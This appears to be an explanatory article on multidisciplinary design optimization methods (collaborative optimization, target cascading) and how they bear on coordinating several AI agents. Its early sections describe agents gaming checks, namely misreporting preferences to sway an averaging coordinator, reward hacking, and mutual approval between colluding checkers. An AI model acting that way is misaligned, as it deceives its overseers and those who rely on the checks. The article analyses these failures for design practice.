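# Coordinating AI agents that each own part of a design, without gaming each other's checks

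## What it means to divide one design among agents

Large engineered products require too many kinds of expertise for one person or program to design alone. An aircraft maker assigns the wing's shape to aerodynamicists, its internal frame to structural engineers and the engines to a propulsion group, and each group has its own requirement to meet, such as low drag or low weight. Developers have recently begun to split long tasks among several AI language models in much the same way. In both cases, the parts must fit together and work as a whole.

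An *agent* is anyone or anything that owns one part of the design, whether an engineering group, an optimization program or an AI model working with tools. Each agent is responsible for a *partial objective*, a goal that covers only part of the design's purpose. Other agents accept its work based on a *check*, which may be a test, a tolerance, a review or just a report.

### Why designers divide the work

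Engineering designs are divided mainly because of the way companies work, according to Martins and Lambe's (2013) survey of methods, *Multidisciplinary Design Optimization*. Engineering groups may sit in different places and communicate infrequently, and they like to keep control of their own procedures instead of passing results up to a central design authority. Speed is a lesser reason. Early researchers in optimization developed decomposition methods so that a computer could solve the small pieces of a problem in parallel, but Martins and Lambe suspect that a good all-in-one solver would be faster for the nonlinear problems of engineering. The groups need not follow academic disciplines. Wings, tail and fuselage can each have an owner, and an industrial-scale problem could have hundreds of owners.

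Language models have a different limit, which is that they often make more mistakes as their context, the text they work from, grows. A fresh agent starts with a short context, but it knows only what its predecessor wrote in a summary. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) modelled dividing a task as helpful once the errors avoided by starting fresh outweigh the errors introduced by handoffs. They measured both kinds of error on a bookkeeping task with one transaction per step, and calculated that a chain of agents handling five steps each should overtake a single agent at about 10 steps. The chain did perform better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they tested only one task and one model, and did no runs at the predicted crossover.

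A ledger is also an easy case because later steps depend on earlier ones and never the reverse. In a wing, the air loads bend the structure, and the bent structure changes the air loads. Engineers use the term *coupling* for the degree to which a change in one agent's part alters what is best or allowed for another's. In the experiments in *When to Use Subagents* (2026), helper agents tended to be useful when the parts of a task had few dependencies between them, and a single agent often did better when the parts were tightly coupled. Aircraft companies still divide tightly coupled designs because they have little choice.

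### Multidisciplinary design optimization

Multidisciplinary design optimization (MDO) is the engineering field that deals most directly with dividing a design. It applies numerical optimization to systems that involve several disciplines, and most of its vocabulary describes which disciplines use which values.

A design variable is a quantity that an optimizer may set. Some design variables are local to one discipline, such as the thickness of a spar inside the wing, which concerns only the structural engineers. Others, such as the wingspan, are shared because more than one discipline uses them in its calculations. Disciplines also need some of each other's results, which Martins and Lambe call coupling variables. For example, a structural analysis needs the loads on the wing's surface, but not the whole computed airflow around it.

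Two groups that need each other's results can wait for each other, or each can work from a copy. The structural program assumes some loads, the aerodynamic program assumes some bent shape, and both run at the same time. By the end the copies have to match the real results. A *consistency constraint* is the equation that requires it. If yᵢ is what discipline i computes and ŷᵢ is the copy that the others use, the constraint is ŷᵢ − yᵢ = 0. Leaving out the equations of the physics, the general problem is then to

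minimize f₀(x, y) + Σᵢ fᵢ(x₀, xᵢ, yᵢ)

subject to the design limits and to ŷᵢ − yᵢ = 0 for every i.

Here x₀ stands for the shared design variables, xᵢ for the design variables local to discipline i, x for all the design variables, and y for all the coupling variables. The function f₀ scores the whole design. Each fᵢ is a *local objective*, a score that one agent can compute from its own part.

Methods for solving this problem differ in who makes the decisions. In a monolithic architecture, a single optimizer sets every variable, and the disciplines only run their analyses and return the results. In one version, the programs exchange loads and deflections until they agree before each optimizer step, so the wing is physically consistent even if the project runs out of time. In another, the optimizer adjusts the copies of the loads and deflections along with the other variables. This lets the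 analyses run in parallel, but the copies aren't guaranteed to match until the end.

In a distributed architecture, each discipline runs its own optimizer over its own variables, and a *coordinator* sets targets or merges the proposals. By contrast, Ellmaier, de Wit and colleagues (2026) observe in *DistributedDesignOptimizer* that the popular monolithic methods distribute the analysis of design choices but centralize the decisions.

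Distributed methods were meant to replace monolithic ones, which use a single central optimizer, but Martins and Lambe concluded that they still seemed to take more computing time. In "Multidisciplinary Design Optimization," a later chapter of the textbook *Engineering Design Optimization*, Martins and Ning write more bluntly that distributed methods have "fallen short" both in saving computing time and in attracting industry use by matching how its teams are organized. Ellmaier and colleagues agree that engineering organizations seldom use even the most promising distributed methods, but attribute much of this to a lack of software, which their paper supplies. Poor performance and missing software may both explain the low adoption.

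A central optimizer must be able to use every group's analysis whenever it needs to, and the groups must let it make their decisions. These conditions may not hold where geography, company habits or the length of a model's context forced the division. When they don't, the agents have to reach agreement in some other way.

### One wing, two thicknesses

A very small example shows what they are up against. Suppose that two agents must settle the thickness of a wing, in some convenient unit. The structures agent keeps a copy t₁ and has the cost (t₁ − 4)². The aerodynamics agent keeps a copy t₂ and has the cost (t₂ − 10)². (The numbers are arbitrary. In a real wing it would usually be the structural engineers who wanted more thickness.)

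Without coordination, one agent chooses a wing thickness of 4 units and the other chooses 10. Each has a cost of zero, a perfect score by its own measure, but the wing can't be built because it can't be both 4 and 10 units thick in the same place.

The missing piece is the consistency constraint t₁ − t₂ = 0. With a single thickness t in both formulas, the total cost is

(t − 4)² + (t − 10)² = 2(t − 7)² + 18,

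which is lowest at t = 7. Each agent then bears a cost of 9, and the total is 18.

The 18 comes from a conflict between the two objectives, so better coordination can't remove it. Every thickness from 4 to 10 is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that any change that helps one agent hurts the other. A thickness of 12 is not, because both agents would gain from going back to 10. The choice of 7 follows from giving the two costs equal weight. A designer who thought the structural cost mattered twice as much would pick 6.

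Real shared variables can be harder than this, because the separate optimizations may have no stopping point like the 4 or the 10. Martins and Ning point out that an aerodynamic optimization alone would keep increasing wingspan to reduce drag, while a structural one alone would keep decreasing it to reduce weight and bending.

### Three failures

This kind of disagreement is normal in design work. Failures are an additional problem, and the wing example shows three of them.

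If both agents edit the same drawing in turn, the rounds of work may never settle. The structures agent sets the thickness to 4, the aerodynamics agent changes it to 10, the structures agent changes it back, and so on until the project runs out of money. Martins and Ning give the same warning about disciplines that each optimize a shared variable. The procedure lacks *convergence*, meaning that repeated rounds approach a fixed design. The fault lies in the procedure, since two agents with exactly the same disagreement could have stopped at 7. Here neither agent's score reflects how much its edit worsens the other's result.

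Giving the drawing one owner stops the endless editing, but can settle it on a poor design. If the structures agent is the owner, the thickness becomes 4 at once and stays there, at a total cost of 36, twice the minimum. Martins and Ning note that in practice the owner's choice will probably also break a constraint of another discipline.

A gentler cure can go wrong too. Add to each agent's cost a *correction*, a term that reflects the effect of its choice on the other part. Let it be (t₁ − t₂)², the squared gap between the two copies. The best choice for the structures agent is now halfway between 4 and the other agent's latest value, and the best choice for the aerodynamics agent is halfway between 10 and the first agent's. Starting from 4 and 10 and moving at the same time, both go to 7 in the first round, which is the right answer. Then they leave it. The next rounds give 5.5 and 8.5,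 then 6.25 and 7.75, and the values close in on 6 and 8, where they stay, two units apart. The process has converged and there is still no wing. (A suitable price on the gap can close it, as in the target cascading methods of vehicle design.)

A design can also be consistent and settled but worse than it need be, even when no agent has overruled another. Martins and Ning show this with a simulated wing that has two variables, the thickness of the spar and the twist toward the tip. An aerodynamic optimizer sets the twist while the thickness stays fixed. A structural optimizer then sets the thickness while the loads stay fixed, and the two repeat until nothing changes. They stop at the stress limit, with more twist than the best wing has. Neither can then improve the wing by changing its own variable, although changing both together would save fuel. This differs from honest disagreement because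 fuel burn is a measure of the whole wing, and another wing would burn less.

The remaining failure is *gaming*, in which an agent satisfies a check without achieving what the check was meant to secure. Suppose a coordinator asks each agent for its ideal thickness and takes the average. The structures agent truthfully reports 4, but the aerodynamics agent, whose true ideal is 10, reports 16. The average is 10, the two copies agree exactly, and each agent appears to have accepted a penalty of 36, although the aerodynamics agent has given up nothing. With a careless tolerance of 6 units, the aerodynamics agent wouldn't even need to misreport, because the original 4 and 10 would pass unchanged.

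When an agent openly argues for 10, the coordinator can weigh the argument. A false report of 16 prevents this and makes the record look better than an open disagreement would. A program that searches for low scores may find such a report simply because it scores well, without any human cunning. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system earns a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading, and it can occur in teams of coding agents as well as in single ones.

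### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures in groups of AI agents by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether their cooperation is wanted.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act incompatibly. To demonstrate it, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

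The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome that is not Pareto optimal among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. This can happen without hostility, as when fishing fleets empty a lake they all depend on. Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason not to want. In the report's example, margins in the German petrol market rose by 28 percent in areas with two competing stations after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

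Hammond and colleagues expect shared objectives, and so miscoordination, mostly where one person or company deploys several agents on a joint task. Dividing a design among agents resembles this case, but if the objective is divided too, the agents have mixed motives. Suppose one agent is responsible for a wing's weight and another for its drag, and both need the wing to exist. If one proposes a thickness of 6 and the other proposes 8, they have a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

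The category fits imperfectly. A wing of thickness 10 obtained by a false report is still Pareto optimal, so it isn't a conflict by this definition. If the agents have no objective beyond their local scores, 4 and 10 is the best possible outcome for both, and whoever wrote the scores is responsible for the failure. Collusion becomes a concern when agents check one another, because two agents that approve each other's work without scrutiny both benefit, while whoever relies on the checks is harmed.

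Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to fade as systems get better at communicating, while conflict and collusion may get worse, because the tension between the agents' objectives and the desired outcome remains. A more capable pair of agents would work out which side of the road to use, but it might also work out sooner that reporting 16 brings the average to 10.

With any divided design, it helps to know what the agents share, which might be one drawing, copies of a few numbers, a written summary, or nothing until the parts meet. It also helps to know who checks the work, whether the checker sees anything beyond what the agent chose to report, and what an agent gains by taking the easiest way to pass the check. In the wing example, reporting 16 leaves the aerodynamics agent better off by 9 and the structures agent worse off by 27.

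## Collaborative optimization in aircraft design, and why it can fail to converge

Collaborative optimization is a method for settling a shared design while each engineering group keeps control of its own part. Robert Braun, Ilan Kroo and colleagues at Stanford University and NASA developed it in the 1990s, mainly for aircraft and launch vehicles. A coordinator, which they call the system level, proposes values for the shared variables. Each group reports how far the proposal is from the nearest design it could accept, and the coordinator looks for the best proposal that every group can meet exactly.

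Engineers have since tried the method on many products, including rocket engines and railway cars. But close to a solution, the disciplines' reports contain almost no information that the coordinator can use. This flaw appears even in a problem with one variable.

### Targets and distances

*Collaborative Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Neural Networks* (de Becdelièvre and Kroo, 2021) uses the example of a small electric aircraft that has to fly a marathon as fast as possible. The body, tail, motor and propeller are fixed, so only the wing and the battery are left to design. An aerodynamics group chooses the wing's span and area, and must produce enough lift to carry the total weight. A propulsion group chooses the motor's voltage and speed, and must produce enough thrust to overcome the drag. The two groups share three quantities: drag, flying speed and battery weight.

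One round of the method has four steps.

1. The coordinator picks a target for each shared quantity. Call the list of targets z.
2. Each discipline looks for a design that meets all of its own constraints and comes as close as possible to the targets. The wingspan stays private to aerodynamics, and the voltage to propulsion.
3. Each discipline reports the squared distance between the targets and the closest values it could reach.
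4. The coordinator uses the reports to choose better targets.

In symbols, discipline i reports

Jᵢ*(z) = the smallest value of ‖z̄ᵢ − z‖²,

where z̄ᵢ is the discipline's own copy of the shared quantities and may take any value that its constraints allow. The coordinator's problem is to minimize f(z) subject to Jᵢ*(z) = 0 for every i. For the marathon aircraft, f is simply minus the speed.

The coordinator can use the discipline's closest values to work out which way to move the targets, because the slope of J* is normally twice the gap between the targets and those values. When every J* is zero, all the disciplines can hit the same targets, so their copies match and the aircraft can be built.

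### The appeal of separate disciplines

Braun, Gage and colleagues (1996), in *Implementation and Performance Issues in Collaborative Optimization*, wanted disciplinary experts to help make design decisions without having to deal with every local change in another group's work. Their method lets each group work without explicit knowledge of the other groups' constraints or variables, and keep most of its existing software. Keeping the software mattered because the effort of setting up new methods was limiting their acceptance.

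They imagined, but didn't build, an auction in which each group would have a fixed number of points to spend on moving the shared variables, so that a group with strong views about one variable could spend its points there.

A discipline's autonomy is limited to deciding how to meet the targets, and its only objective is to get close to them. If the structural engineers also want a cheap wing, that goal has to go into the coordinator's objective, as Alexandrov and Kodiyalam (1998) point out in *Initial Results of an MDO Method Evaluation Study*. They also expected the method to suit only problems in which the disciplines share few quantities. Within those limits, collaborative optimization looks a lot like ordinary engineering management, and de Becdelièvre and Kroo call it the architecture closest to current practice.

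### A constraint with no price

Suppose the coordinator minimizes f(z) = z, and one discipline can only meet its constraints when z ≥ 2. The solution is z = 2.

If the coordinator had the requirement as a formula, 2 − z ≤ 0, an ordinary optimizer could confirm this answer by balancing slopes. As z increases, the objective rises at a rate of 1 and the constraint function falls at a rate of 1. The balance

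1 + λ × (−1) = 0

holds when λ = 1. The number λ is a *multiplier*, or Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on violating the constraint. A price of 1 means that easing the requirement by a small amount would lower the objective by the same amount. Standard optimizers rely on this balance to choose their steps and to recognize when they have finished.

In collaborative optimization the coordinator has only the discipline's report, which is

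J*(z) = (2 − z)² when z is below 2, and 0 otherwise.

For z below 2, the slope of J* is −2(2 − z), which approaches 0 as z approaches 2. At the solution, the balance would require 1 + λ × 0 = 0, which no λ satisfies.

Alexandrov and Lewis (2002), in *Analytical and Computational Aspects of Collaborative Optimization for Multidisciplinary Design*, proved that this is a general feature of the method. Wherever a discipline can meet the targets exactly, the slope of its J* is zero in every direction. DeMiguel and Murray (2000) also examined the difficulty in *An analysis of collaborative optimization methods*. Replacing a requirement with a squared distance causes the difficulty, even when the original design problem is well behaved, as it is here.

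Alexandrov and Lewis tested what this does to a real optimizer. Their smallest example minimizes s between 0 and 1, with one discipline requiring s ≥ 0 and the other s ≤ 1. They ran NPSOL, a standard optimization program, from s = 0.001, which satisfies both disciplines and is close to the correct answer of 0. Both reports and both slopes were zero there, so nothing limited the program's first step, which went to −0.999. Over the next 13 iterations it moved back to −0.014, while the weight it placed on violations grew from about 4 to 4,700,000.

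The second example has three system-level variables and a best possible value of 0.0505. From one starting point, the program found the answer after several hundred analyses. From another, which both disciplines could already meet, it stopped after a few iterations at 16.46, more than 300 times the best value. From a point much closer to the solution, it stopped at a value over 20 percent too high. An engineer would normally check the balance of slopes to tell a false stop from a true one, but this problem has no such balance.

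Braun and colleagues had already seen a related symptom. Their optimizer approximated each constraint with a straight line. At z = 1 in the example above, J* is 1 and its slope is −2, so the line reaches zero at z = 1.5, halfway to the goal. The next steps go to 1.75 and 1.875, each covering half of the remaining distance. They got better results by writing the constraint as J* ≤ 0 instead of J* = 0. The two constraints are equivalent because a squared distance can't be negative. But the straight-line approximation can be negative, so with the inequality the optimizer could take longer steps when they improved the objective.

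Another early version of the method drops the square, so the coordinator compares the copies with the targets directly. In the example, the constraint function becomes 2 − z when z is below 2 and 0 when z is above it. The slope jumps from −1 to 0 at the solution, which causes trouble for programs that assume smooth functions. Alexandrov and Lewis stopped one such run after 500 rounds and more than 3,000 optimizations in each discipline, when its objective was still 2.7 times the best value.

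### Using up the tolerance

In practice, engineers usually accept a small mismatch and require only that J* ≤ ε for some small ε. With ε = 0.0001, the example requires (2 − z)² ≤ 0.0001, so z can go as low as 1.99. The slope of J* there is −0.02, and the balance 1 + λ × (−0.02) = 0 gives λ = 50, so the optimizer now has a solution with a valid multiplier. This solution passes the check, although the discipline that needed 2 gets only 1.99.

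The optimizer was told to minimize z and allowed to leave a squared gap of up to 0.0001. It used the whole allowance because every increase in the gap improved the objective. This is gaming only in a broad sense, since nobody was deceived, but it will happen whenever a requirement prevents a better score. The optimizer will end up at the edge of the tolerance, so the tolerance in effect shifts the requirement.

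Because J* is a squared distance, the requirement moves further than the tolerance might suggest.

| Tolerance on J* | Answer | Shortfall | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 1.999 | 0.001 | 500 |

Making the tolerance a hundred times tighter makes the shortfall only ten times smaller, and it makes the multiplier ten times larger, which brings back the original difficulty. A discipline that knew the tolerance could ask for 2.01 to get the 2 it needed, but it would then be reporting a requirement it doesn't have.

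Alexandrov and Lewis saw the same effect in their second example. With a tolerance of 0.001, the program returned an objective of 0.0323, which is 36 percent better than the best possible design. The result was still 12 percent too good at a tolerance of 0.0001, and about 1 percent too good at 0.000001. They remark that relaxing the constraints sometimes allowed them "to solve the wrong problem more easily." But from the bad starting point, the program got stuck near 4.8 at every tolerance they tried.

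Martins and Lambe take a milder view in their survey. They consider a relaxed tolerance, usually one in a million, the simplest and most effective fix, and see no practical harm in a mismatch smaller than the model's other errors. That seems right for a wing that is a thousandth of a unit too thin, but it is hard to know in advance that the effect will be so small. An engineer may accept an error of 1 kg in an aircraft's takeoff weight, but Alexandrov and Lewis note that converting this into a tolerance on J* requires the multiplier, which is unknown until the problem is solved.

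### Cost and failure in NASA's tests

Alexandrov and Kodiyalam compared collaborative optimization with the two single-optimizer methods described earlier: the conventional one, in which the analyses agree before each step, and the one with adjustable copies. They did little tuning because they wanted to know what a reasonably intelligent user who hadn't developed the method would experience.

Collaborative optimization was suitable for seven of the ten problems. It needed an average of 13,065 disciplinary analyses on the first problem and 18,005 on the second, compared with 667 and 275 for the conventional method. It beat the conventional method on only one problem and never beat the single optimizer with copies. It also failed to find a solution more often than the other methods.

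One of the problems was to maximize the power density of a small electronic device, with an electrical group and a thermal group sharing resistances and temperatures. The tolerance on each discrepancy, J*, was 0.0001. From four starting points, the conventional method reached almost the same power density, about 640,000 watts per cubic meter, in no more than 498 analyses. Collaborative optimization took roughly 14,000 to 26,000 analyses. Two of its runs failed at around a tenth of that power density. A third stopped at 352,000 with one discrepancy exactly at the tolerance. The fourth ended nearly 3 percent above the conventional answer, but both discrepancies exceeded the tolerance, so this may be another case where a small disagreement allowed an impossible result.

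The test problems were small, and several of the averages come from a single run. Alexandrov and Kodiyalam therefore call the results inconclusive, although they match what the theory predicts. Researchers have also reported many successes with collaborative optimization, but Alexandrov and Lewis warn against counting them, because researchers seldom publish failures and can, with enough effort, adapt almost any method to one problem.

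### Concurrent subspace optimization

Some of those successes came on problems that a rival method, concurrent subspace optimization, had failed to solve. In that method, which Jaroslaw Sobieszczanski-Sobieski of NASA proposed in 1988, each group minimizes the objective of the whole design using only its own variables. To keep a group from violating the others' constraints, its problem includes a rough linear model of them, condensed into one constraint per group.

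The coordinator divides responsibility for satisfying constraints among the groups. If the design violates the structural group's constraint, for example, the coordinator might make the structural group responsible for 70 percent of the correction and the aerodynamics group for 30 percent. Once the constraint is satisfied, it can arrange trades that let one group violate the constraint by some amount if another oversatisfies it by the same amount. After each round, the coordinator adjusts the shares and trades to improve the predicted objective.

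In *Optimization by Nonhierarchical Asynchronous Decomposition*, Shankar, Ribbens and colleagues (1992) tried this on a problem with two variables, one for each group. The original procedure reached the solution when the groups' constraints were independent. When the constraints were coupled, the procedure oscillated, converged to a wrong answer or stopped because a group's problem had no solution.

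They traced the failures to the way the procedure assigned responsibility. A group could receive a share of a correction that it could not deliver. The procedure also permanently switched off the shares for a constraint once it had been met, so if the design violated that constraint again, no group was responsible for fixing it.

Shankar and colleagues repaired both faults and made several other changes, after which the procedure always converged for the two-variable problem. For a problem with six variables and three groups, it reached the solution only when there was no coupling, and failed in all 20 coupled runs. A version they published in 1993 did somewhat better, usually converging when the coupling was weak, though often after more than 100 rounds.

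Braun and colleagues ran collaborative optimization on the same six-variable problem. All 25 runs converged, in 19 to 22 rounds, and stronger coupling made no difference. This is good evidence that it was the better of the two methods on these problems. However, the number of rounds understates the computation required, because every round includes a complete optimization in each discipline. The missing multiplier also remains a flaw, even though one implementation succeeded on a few quadratic problems. Alexandrov and Lewis demonstrated that flaw on problems that were no harder.

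### Repairs, and what each makes the disciplines share

DeMiguel and Murray's fix, modified collaborative optimization, requires no new information from the disciplines about each other. Instead of requiring zero mismatch, the coordinator adds a penalty of w times the mismatch, unsquared, to its objective. In the example, it minimizes z + w(2 − z) when z is below 2, and z otherwise. If w is greater than 1, lowering z below 2 increases the penalty by more than it reduces z, so the minimum is exactly 2, with no tolerance needed. Some extra variables smooth out the kink at 2.

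The catch is that w has to exceed the multiplier of the original requirement. That is 1 here, but unknown in a real design. According to Martins and Lambe, Brown and Olds tried the method on a launch vehicle and found that a high charge left the optimizer stuck at its starting design, while a low one gave poor convergence. No value they tried produced a design close to those from other methods. (The target cascading methods of vehicle design adjust the price as they go, using augmented Lagrangian methods.)

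Enhanced collaborative optimization, which Roth and Kroo introduced in 2008, makes the disciplines share much more. Each sends the others a linear model of its own constraints and receives a quadratic model of the objective for the whole design. The method also reverses the roles, so the disciplines improve the design and the coordinator only reconciles their proposals by averaging the values they prefer. In the example, the discipline that needs z ≥ 2 would send the others the constraint 2 − z ≤ 0, and any discipline trying to reduce z would have an ordinary constraint with a multiplier of 1.

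Averaging rewarded a false report in the two-agent wing example, where each agent minimized its own objective. Here the disciplines all work from approximations of the same objective, so they have much less reason to exaggerate. Each discipline is penalized for the squared distance between its values and the coordinator's, but only an infinitely large penalty would make them match exactly.

Roth's tests showed that the enhanced method needed fewer disciplinary analyses than the original, but required extra time to build and update the models. It also loses some of the original's appeal, because each group must now account for the others' constraints. Alexandrov and Lewis conjectured that no method may offer both complete autonomy for the disciplines and a problem that optimizers can solve efficiently and reliably.

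*On the Relationship between Bilevel Decomposition Algorithms and Direct Interior-Point Methods* makes a different concession by running the lower-level problems for only one iteration before control returns to the coordinator. The procedure then resembles a single optimizer working on the whole problem, and the paper proves that it converges quickly from a start close enough to the solution. However, a discipline working this way would no longer complete its own design in each round.

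The coordinator can also learn from the disciplines' past answers. De Becdelièvre and Kroo trained a neural network for each discipline to estimate the distance from any target to the edge of what the discipline can achieve. The distance is positive if the target is outside the edge and negative if it is inside. For z ≥ 2 this function is 2 − z again, so its slope at the boundary is not zero. The coordinator checks only the sign, so nobody has to choose a tolerance.

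On the marathon aircraft, their method came within 5 percent of the best speed after an average of 6 rounds, compared with 74 for conventional collaborative optimization. The number of aerodynamic evaluations fell from 2,161 to 110. Using a more common kind of statistical model, fitted to J* itself, took 18 rounds and 267 evaluations. Much of the gain therefore came from replacing full analyses with a faster approximation. They acknowledge that a single optimizer could easily solve a problem this small.

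### The Bayesian version and its wing

*Bayesian Algorithm for Collaborative Optimization with Application to Aircraft Design* (Belhafnaoui and Diouane, 2026) uses statistical models at both levels to estimate the objective, the constraints and the mismatches, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The optimizers search these models for promising designs, and each discipline then runs its real analysis only twice per round. The disciplines share their results with a common model-building procedure but don't need to see each other's constraints.

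Belhafnaoui and Diouane compared their version with three others on a small two-discipline problem, using 50 runs of up to 300 evaluations each. Theirs reached the lowest typical objective and brought the mismatch close to zero. The modified version was the slowest, but they had implemented it by setting the shared variables to the average of the disciplines' copies, rather than by using DeMiguel and Murray's fixed penalty. They didn't test the enhanced version.

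Belhafnaoui and Diouane's larger test was a transport aircraft's wing, designed to minimize the fuel for a 10,000 km flight. An aerodynamics program chose the twist along the wing and a structural program chose the thickness of the spar. The reported fuel fell from 803 to 252 kilonewtons in 1,000 evaluations, and they describe the final design, found at evaluation 886, as feasible.

"Feasible" here means that the design violated none of the limits on lift, stress and bending. The two disciplines still disagreed, with a total mismatch of 0.089 against the experiments' stated tolerance of 0.001. Because the mismatch is a weighted sum of squares, on variables scaled to run from 0 to 1, its square root is a better guide to its size, and at about 0.3 that doesn't look negligible.

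The reported fuel saving is also doubtful. The listed lift-to-drag ratio worsened from 33.3 to 25.4. By the paper's own range formula, that raises the fuel burned from about 19 percent of the aircraft's weight without fuel to about 26 percent. For fuel to fall from 803 to 252 kilonewtons, the weight without fuel would have to drop by some 3,200 kilonewtons. Only the wing structure's weight can change, and the problem limits it to a range of 590 kilonewtons.

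The likely explanation is that the coordinator calculates fuel from its own copies of lift and drag. Its initial guesses give a lift-to-drag ratio of 12, compared with the 33.3 listed for the starting wing, and the mismatch at that point was 14.5. The 803 kilonewtons would then describe an aircraft for which the two disciplines' values were inconsistent, making it a poor baseline for measuring the improvement.

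## Target cascading in vehicle design, where prices bring the parts into agreement

Car makers set targets for a whole vehicle, such as fuel economy and ride quality, then work out what the engine, suspension and other parts must do to meet them. The industry calls this target cascading. Around 2000, Panos Papalambros and colleagues at the University of Michigan turned it into an optimization method called analytical target cascading.

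Like collaborative optimization, target cascading passes targets down and achievable values back up, but it adds a penalty for any mismatch between them to the objectives of the agents on both sides. A penalty alone usually leaves a small mismatch, and adding a price on the mismatch removes it. On well-behaved problems, the agents then provably reach the best design for the whole, as long as each optimizes its own part honestly.

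### From the whole vehicle to its springs

Michelena, Park and Papalambros (2002), in *Convergence Properties of Analytical Target Cascading*, arrange the vehicle as a tree, with the whole vehicle at the top and the body, powertrain, chassis, electronics and climate control below it. The body divides again into parts such as the glass and the bare metal shell. Each agent receives targets from the agent above it, chooses its own design variables, sets targets for the agents below, and reports what its part can achieve. Its objective includes a penalty for missing the targets from above and another for setting targets that the lower parts can't meet. If two agents under the same parent share a variable, the parent keeps a master copy that both must match.

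In *Analytical Target Cascading in Automotive Vehicle Design*, Kim, Rideout and colleagues (2003) applied the method to the chassis of a sport-utility vehicle. They translated targets for ride quality and handling into targets for models of the suspension, tires and springs. Designers can use the process to learn early that some targets are incompatible, and how much of one they must give up to meet another.

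*Design Optimization Practice in Product Development* (Papalambros, 2002) describes a hybrid-electric army truck, with one design problem for the vehicle and four for its suspensions. The engineers wanted at least 50 percent better fuel efficiency than the existing truck, with no loss of performance. The design met its targets for the loaded truck (22,977 kg) but missed those for the truck with a trailer (38,886 kg). Papalambros concluded that the trailer targets were too strict.

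Once a response reached its target, it stopped contributing to the objective, so the optimizer did not try to improve it further. In a second study, the engineers removed the fixed targets and had the optimizer improve every response as much as it could, and ride quality rose dramatically. The design could pass the original check while still well short of its best.

Industry has taken some interest in the formal method. In *Optimal Design of Commercial Vehicle Systems Using Analytical Target Cascading*, Kang, Papalambros and colleagues (2012) report applying it with Hyundai and the engineering software company Altair. But according to *Target Cascading Kinematics and Compliance Tables to Suspension Design* (2026), turning targets into the geometry of a suspension still often involves trial and error.

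### Why a penalty leaves a gap

In the wing example, where the structures agent wants a thickness of 4 and the aerodynamics agent wants 10, adding the squared gap to both costs left the copies at 6 and 8. With a weight w on that penalty, the agents minimize

(t₁ − 4)² + w(t₁ − t₂)² and (t₂ − 10)² + w(t₁ − t₂)².

The agents stop moving when the pull of each one's own cost balances the pull of the penalty:

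t₁ − 4 = w(t₂ − t₁) and 10 − t₂ = w(t₂ − t₁).

Adding the two equations gives a gap of t₂ − t₁ = 6/(1 + 2w). A larger weight shrinks the gap, but no finite weight makes it zero. A larger weight also slows the agents down. The last column below shows how many rounds of taking turns they need to cover 99 percent of the distance to their final values.

| Weight w | Final gap | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
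| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 232 |

A weight of 100 keeps the structures agent's copy close to its partner's. If the aerodynamics agent's copy is 10, the structures agent chooses 9.94, although 4 would best meet its own objective.

The gap remains because a squared penalty has zero slope where the copies are equal, which is also why collaborative optimization had no multipliers. If both agents wanted 7, there would be no gap, and any positive weight would work.

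Michalek and Papalambros (2004), in *An Efficient Weighting Update Method to Achieve Acceptable Consistency Deviation*, showed that real hierarchies behave the same way. Any positive weights lead to a consistent design if some design meets the top-level targets exactly, but finite weights generally leave a mismatch if none does. Michelena and colleagues' earlier claim that suitable weights would bring the mismatches to zero therefore holds for unreachable targets only as the weights approach infinity. Managers often choose such "stretch" targets to motivate people.

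Michalek and Papalambros propose choosing an acceptable mismatch, solving the problem, estimating the weights that would achieve that mismatch, and solving again. In the wing example, a mismatch of 0.01 would require a weight of about 300. They warn against starting with very large weights, which can badly slow an optimization program or prevent it from finding a solution.

### Adding a price

The alternative is to keep the penalty small and add a multiplier, v, that acts as a price on thickness. The combined objective, called an augmented Lagrangian, is

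(t₁ − 4)² + (t₂ − 10)² + v(t₂ − t₁) + w(t₂ − t₁)².

Each unit of thickness adds the price v to the aerodynamics agent's objective and subtracts it from the structures agent's. At a price of 6, the agents agree even without the penalty. The structures agent minimizes (t₁ − 4)² − 6t₁, the aerodynamics agent minimizes (t₂ − 10)² + 6t₂, and both choose 7. The price works because, at 7, a small increase in thickness raises (t₁ − 4)² at a rate of 6 per unit and lowers (t₂ − 10)² at the same rate.

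Nobody knows in advance that the right price is 6, so the agents have to find it. Tosserams, Etman and colleagues (2006), in *An augmented Lagrangian relaxation for analytical target cascading*, use a standard rule, which in this notation is

new v = old v + 2w(t₂ − t₁).

If the aerodynamics agent proposes a thicker wing than the structures agent does, the price of thickness rises. The price stops changing only when the two agents' thickness values match.

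One version, the method of multipliers, lets the agents settle completely before each price change. With w = 1, the gap goes from 2 to 0.67 to 0.22, but each figure takes several rounds to reach. Tosserams and colleagues also tried the alternating direction method of multipliers, in which each agent solves its problem only once between price changes. Davenport and Romberg, in lecture notes from Georgia Tech (2026), describe it as three repeated steps: optimize one block of variables, optimize the other, and update the multipliers. If the aerodynamics agent's copy starts at 10 and the price at 0, the rounds are as follows.

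| Round | t₁ | t₂ | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 7.75 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.375 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 7 | 7.003 | 5.994 |

The gap halves every round while the weight stays at 1. (The structures agent gets to 7 immediately only because the numbers in this example are so symmetrical.)

Under these rules, the agents must take turns. If both move at once from 4 and 10, they never settle. Their copies end up near 6 and 8 in one round and 8 and 6 in the next, while the price jumps between about 8 and 4. In a tree with many levels, agents exchange values only with adjacent levels, so Tosserams and colleagues solve all the odd levels together and then all the even ones. *Diagonal Quadratic Approximation for Parallelization of Analytical Target Cascading* (Li, Lu and Michalek, 2007) approximates the part of the penalty that links two agents, so that all the agents can work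 at the same time.

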